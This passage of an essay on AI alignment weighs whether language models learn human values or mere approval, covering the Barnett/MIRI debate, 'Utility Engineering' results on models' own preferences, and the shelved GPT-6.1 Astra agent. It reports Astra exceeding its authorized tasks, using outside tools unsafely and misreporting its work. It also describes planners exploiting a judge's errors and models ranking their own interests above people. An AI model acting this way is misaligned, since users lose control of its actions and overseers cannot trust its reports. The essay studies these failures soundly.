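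In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one participant thought people were using "human values" in two senses. Some meant the answers people give when asked about their values, which GPT-4 could supply as an ordinary person could. MIRI's researchers meant something closer to the conclusions people would reach after long and careful deliberation, which might involve ideas nobody has had yet.

Another participant argued similarly that a program that consults GPT-4 about what is good takes very few bits to write, but so does a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers, and nobody thinks the phone call solves much of the alignment problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would be slow and would not know the background to the decision, while a language model could be part of the machine and follow its whole train of thought. This is a good reply to the practical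 objections, but it does not help choose between the four rows of the table, because a faster and better informed stranger would still have to decide which row to report.

Companies make much of this choice when they turn a text predictor into a chatbot by training it further on people's comparisons between answers, and often on examples or written principles of their own. Cheung and her colleagues compared models with and without this further training and concluded that it was the likely source of the excessive preference for inaction and the tendency to say "no". A chatbot's judgements therefore depend on the text it learned from, and also on who rated its answers, what instructions the raters had and what the company wanted.

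Ratings are consistent with both the hypothesis that the machine should do what people value and the hypothesis that it should do what people approve of when they see it. The two agree in ordinary cases. They differ over plans that look excellent but do hidden harm, and raters misjudge those plans. Soares recalled that Yudkowsky had long used such cases to explain the problem. An AI considering both hypotheses could construct such a plan, see that people rated it highly, and conclude that its goal was approval.

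A language model's errors in judging plans matter more when a machine uses it to search for plans than when a person asks it questions. Suppose the model wrongly approves one in every 10,000 harmful plans it is shown. A person who asks about one plan will rarely be misled. A planner that submits a million harmful plans will get about a hundred approved, and if those look better than every harmless plan, it will choose one of them. For this reason, Soares argued that the hard part of specifying values is finding a target that remains good under strong optimization. He thought a person's answers to ethical dilemmas do not provide such a target, even if they are all sensible. Barnett accepted that pushing a human-level specification to extremes might expose strange errors, and that superintelligent systems would need further work. He still thought millions of AIs with roughly human values would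 help greatly with that work.

The description that the model judges can also mislead it. An Arbital page that Barnett quotes describes the ideal as a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. A chatbot judges only a paragraph or picture that someone has produced. If the paragraph leaves out a massacre, even a judge with perfectly humane values will approve of the result. Wentworth's machine that learns to keep genocides out of the news could win such a judge's approval in the same way.

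### Acting on the right one

A text predictor can continue the notes of a devoted doctor or of a poisoner, so its predictions alone do not show that it has goals. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* holds that training purely on prediction should produce a predictor and not an agent with goals, and reports that this has remained true as models have grown much larger. It puts the probability of serious trouble from this source at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. According to the essay, the main problem of this type so far has been *misaligned personas*. A persona is a character that the model plays, such as the helpful assistant a company offers its customers.

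Some participants in the Barnett discussion doubted that predicting human preferences is sharply distinct from caring about them. When a chatbot's whole job is to write an answer, predicting what a helpful assistant would write is nearly the same as being helpful. One researcher asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them, since nobody had examined its motives. The challenge is reasonable because, although a model's developers can read every number inside it, the numbers aren't labeled as beliefs or preferences.

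Another participant granted that current models care about people's preferences, but thought the important question was whether more powerful models would care *robustly*. Such models would care about nothing else, generalize correctly to new situations, and continue to behave well under much stronger optimization. A model that users could not trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs, would have been evidence of this robustness.

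Making a model better at prediction does not necessarily make human values a more likely goal for it. Suppose that a weak model needs 1,000 bits to point to human values and 980 to point to human approval, while a better model, with clearer concepts of both, needs only 60 and 40. Human values are now much easier to point to, but the gap is still 20 bits. If training favours simpler goals by a factor of two for every bit, it still favours approval by about a million to one. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning comes from another reply to Barnett. On this view, the goal a model acquires depends on how complex the intended goal is compared with the alternatives that would do equally well in training. Better language models lower the complexity of every goal they can describe, and nobody has measured the differences that remain.

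### Measuring a model's own preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a language model's stated preferences form a consistent utility function. They described pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving some number of lives, and asked the model which it preferred.

The statistical model gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation around it. If two outcomes differ in average utility by 1, and the random part of the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher average utility 84% of the time. Suppose it chooses A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. The average utilities of A and C should then differ by 2, so with the same amount of variation it should choose A over C about 98% of the time. If it chose A over C only half the time, its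 choices would not fit the statistical model. A utility function can summarize a language model's preferences if its answers mostly pass such checks.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and concluded that models develop value systems that nobody designed. Some of these values were unwelcome. In some cases, a model ranked its own interests above those of some people. The researchers therefore proposed "utility control", which means changing a model's utilities and not only its outward behaviour. In one trial, training a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly reduced its political bias.

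A coherent set of answers can reflect any values. The cousin who cares only about a hormone level, for example, satisfies every axiom. The finding that models become more coherent is therefore evidence that their answers are not random noise, but not that the models become more humane.

The way researchers ask can also create preferences. If the only permitted answers are A and B, a model cannot say that two lives are equally valuable, and a slight leaning may look like a ranking of people. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers to surveys of cultural values were highly unstable across different ways of presenting the questions, and that small changes in method could greatly alter the results. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders to guard against the effect of order. But a model that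 always picks the first option will then choose each option 50% of the time and appear indifferent between them.

Even a stable ranking may not be the model's own. A text predictor playing a consistent character will give that character's answers, much as a novelist can answer a questionnaire on behalf of a villain. What a model says it prefers may also differ from what it does when it has tools and a task. Anna's observers had the same difficulty with her reported wish for fruit, but a model does not share the evolved ways in which humans interpret one another. A utility function fitted to a model's answers can help predict similar answers. Treating it as what the model will pursue requires assuming that the model's answers and actions have the same source.

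### An agent that exceeded its authority

Developers can compare a model's words with its actions when it works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of one such agent, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in the company's own testing the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that in some cases it turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

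The published accounts do not establish whether Astra recognised that a step needed permission and took it anyway, or wrongly predicted that the user would not mind. The first would be a failure to act on a correct prediction of what the user wanted. The inaccurate reports fit that explanation somewhat better, and OpenAI described the behaviour as deceptive. But an agent can also misreport its work through error, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes only what the model did and disclosed in the tests.

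The limits of a task depend partly on values. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip has probably authorised it to compare prices but probably not to cancel his existing hotel booking, though he mentioned neither. Astra had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", giving up before finishing a difficult task. According to Digital Trends, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. People would not want to use an agent that asked about every step, even though it would never exceed its authority.

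A simple experiment could help show whether an agent exceeds its authority because it misunderstands what users want or because it fails to act on what it understands. Researchers could take each step where the agent exceeded its authority, describe it to the same model in a fresh conversation, and ask whether the user would have wanted to be consulted. If the model usually answered no, it would need a better understanding of users. If it usually answered yes, it could predict what users want, and the problem would more probably lie in how its predictions are turned into actions.
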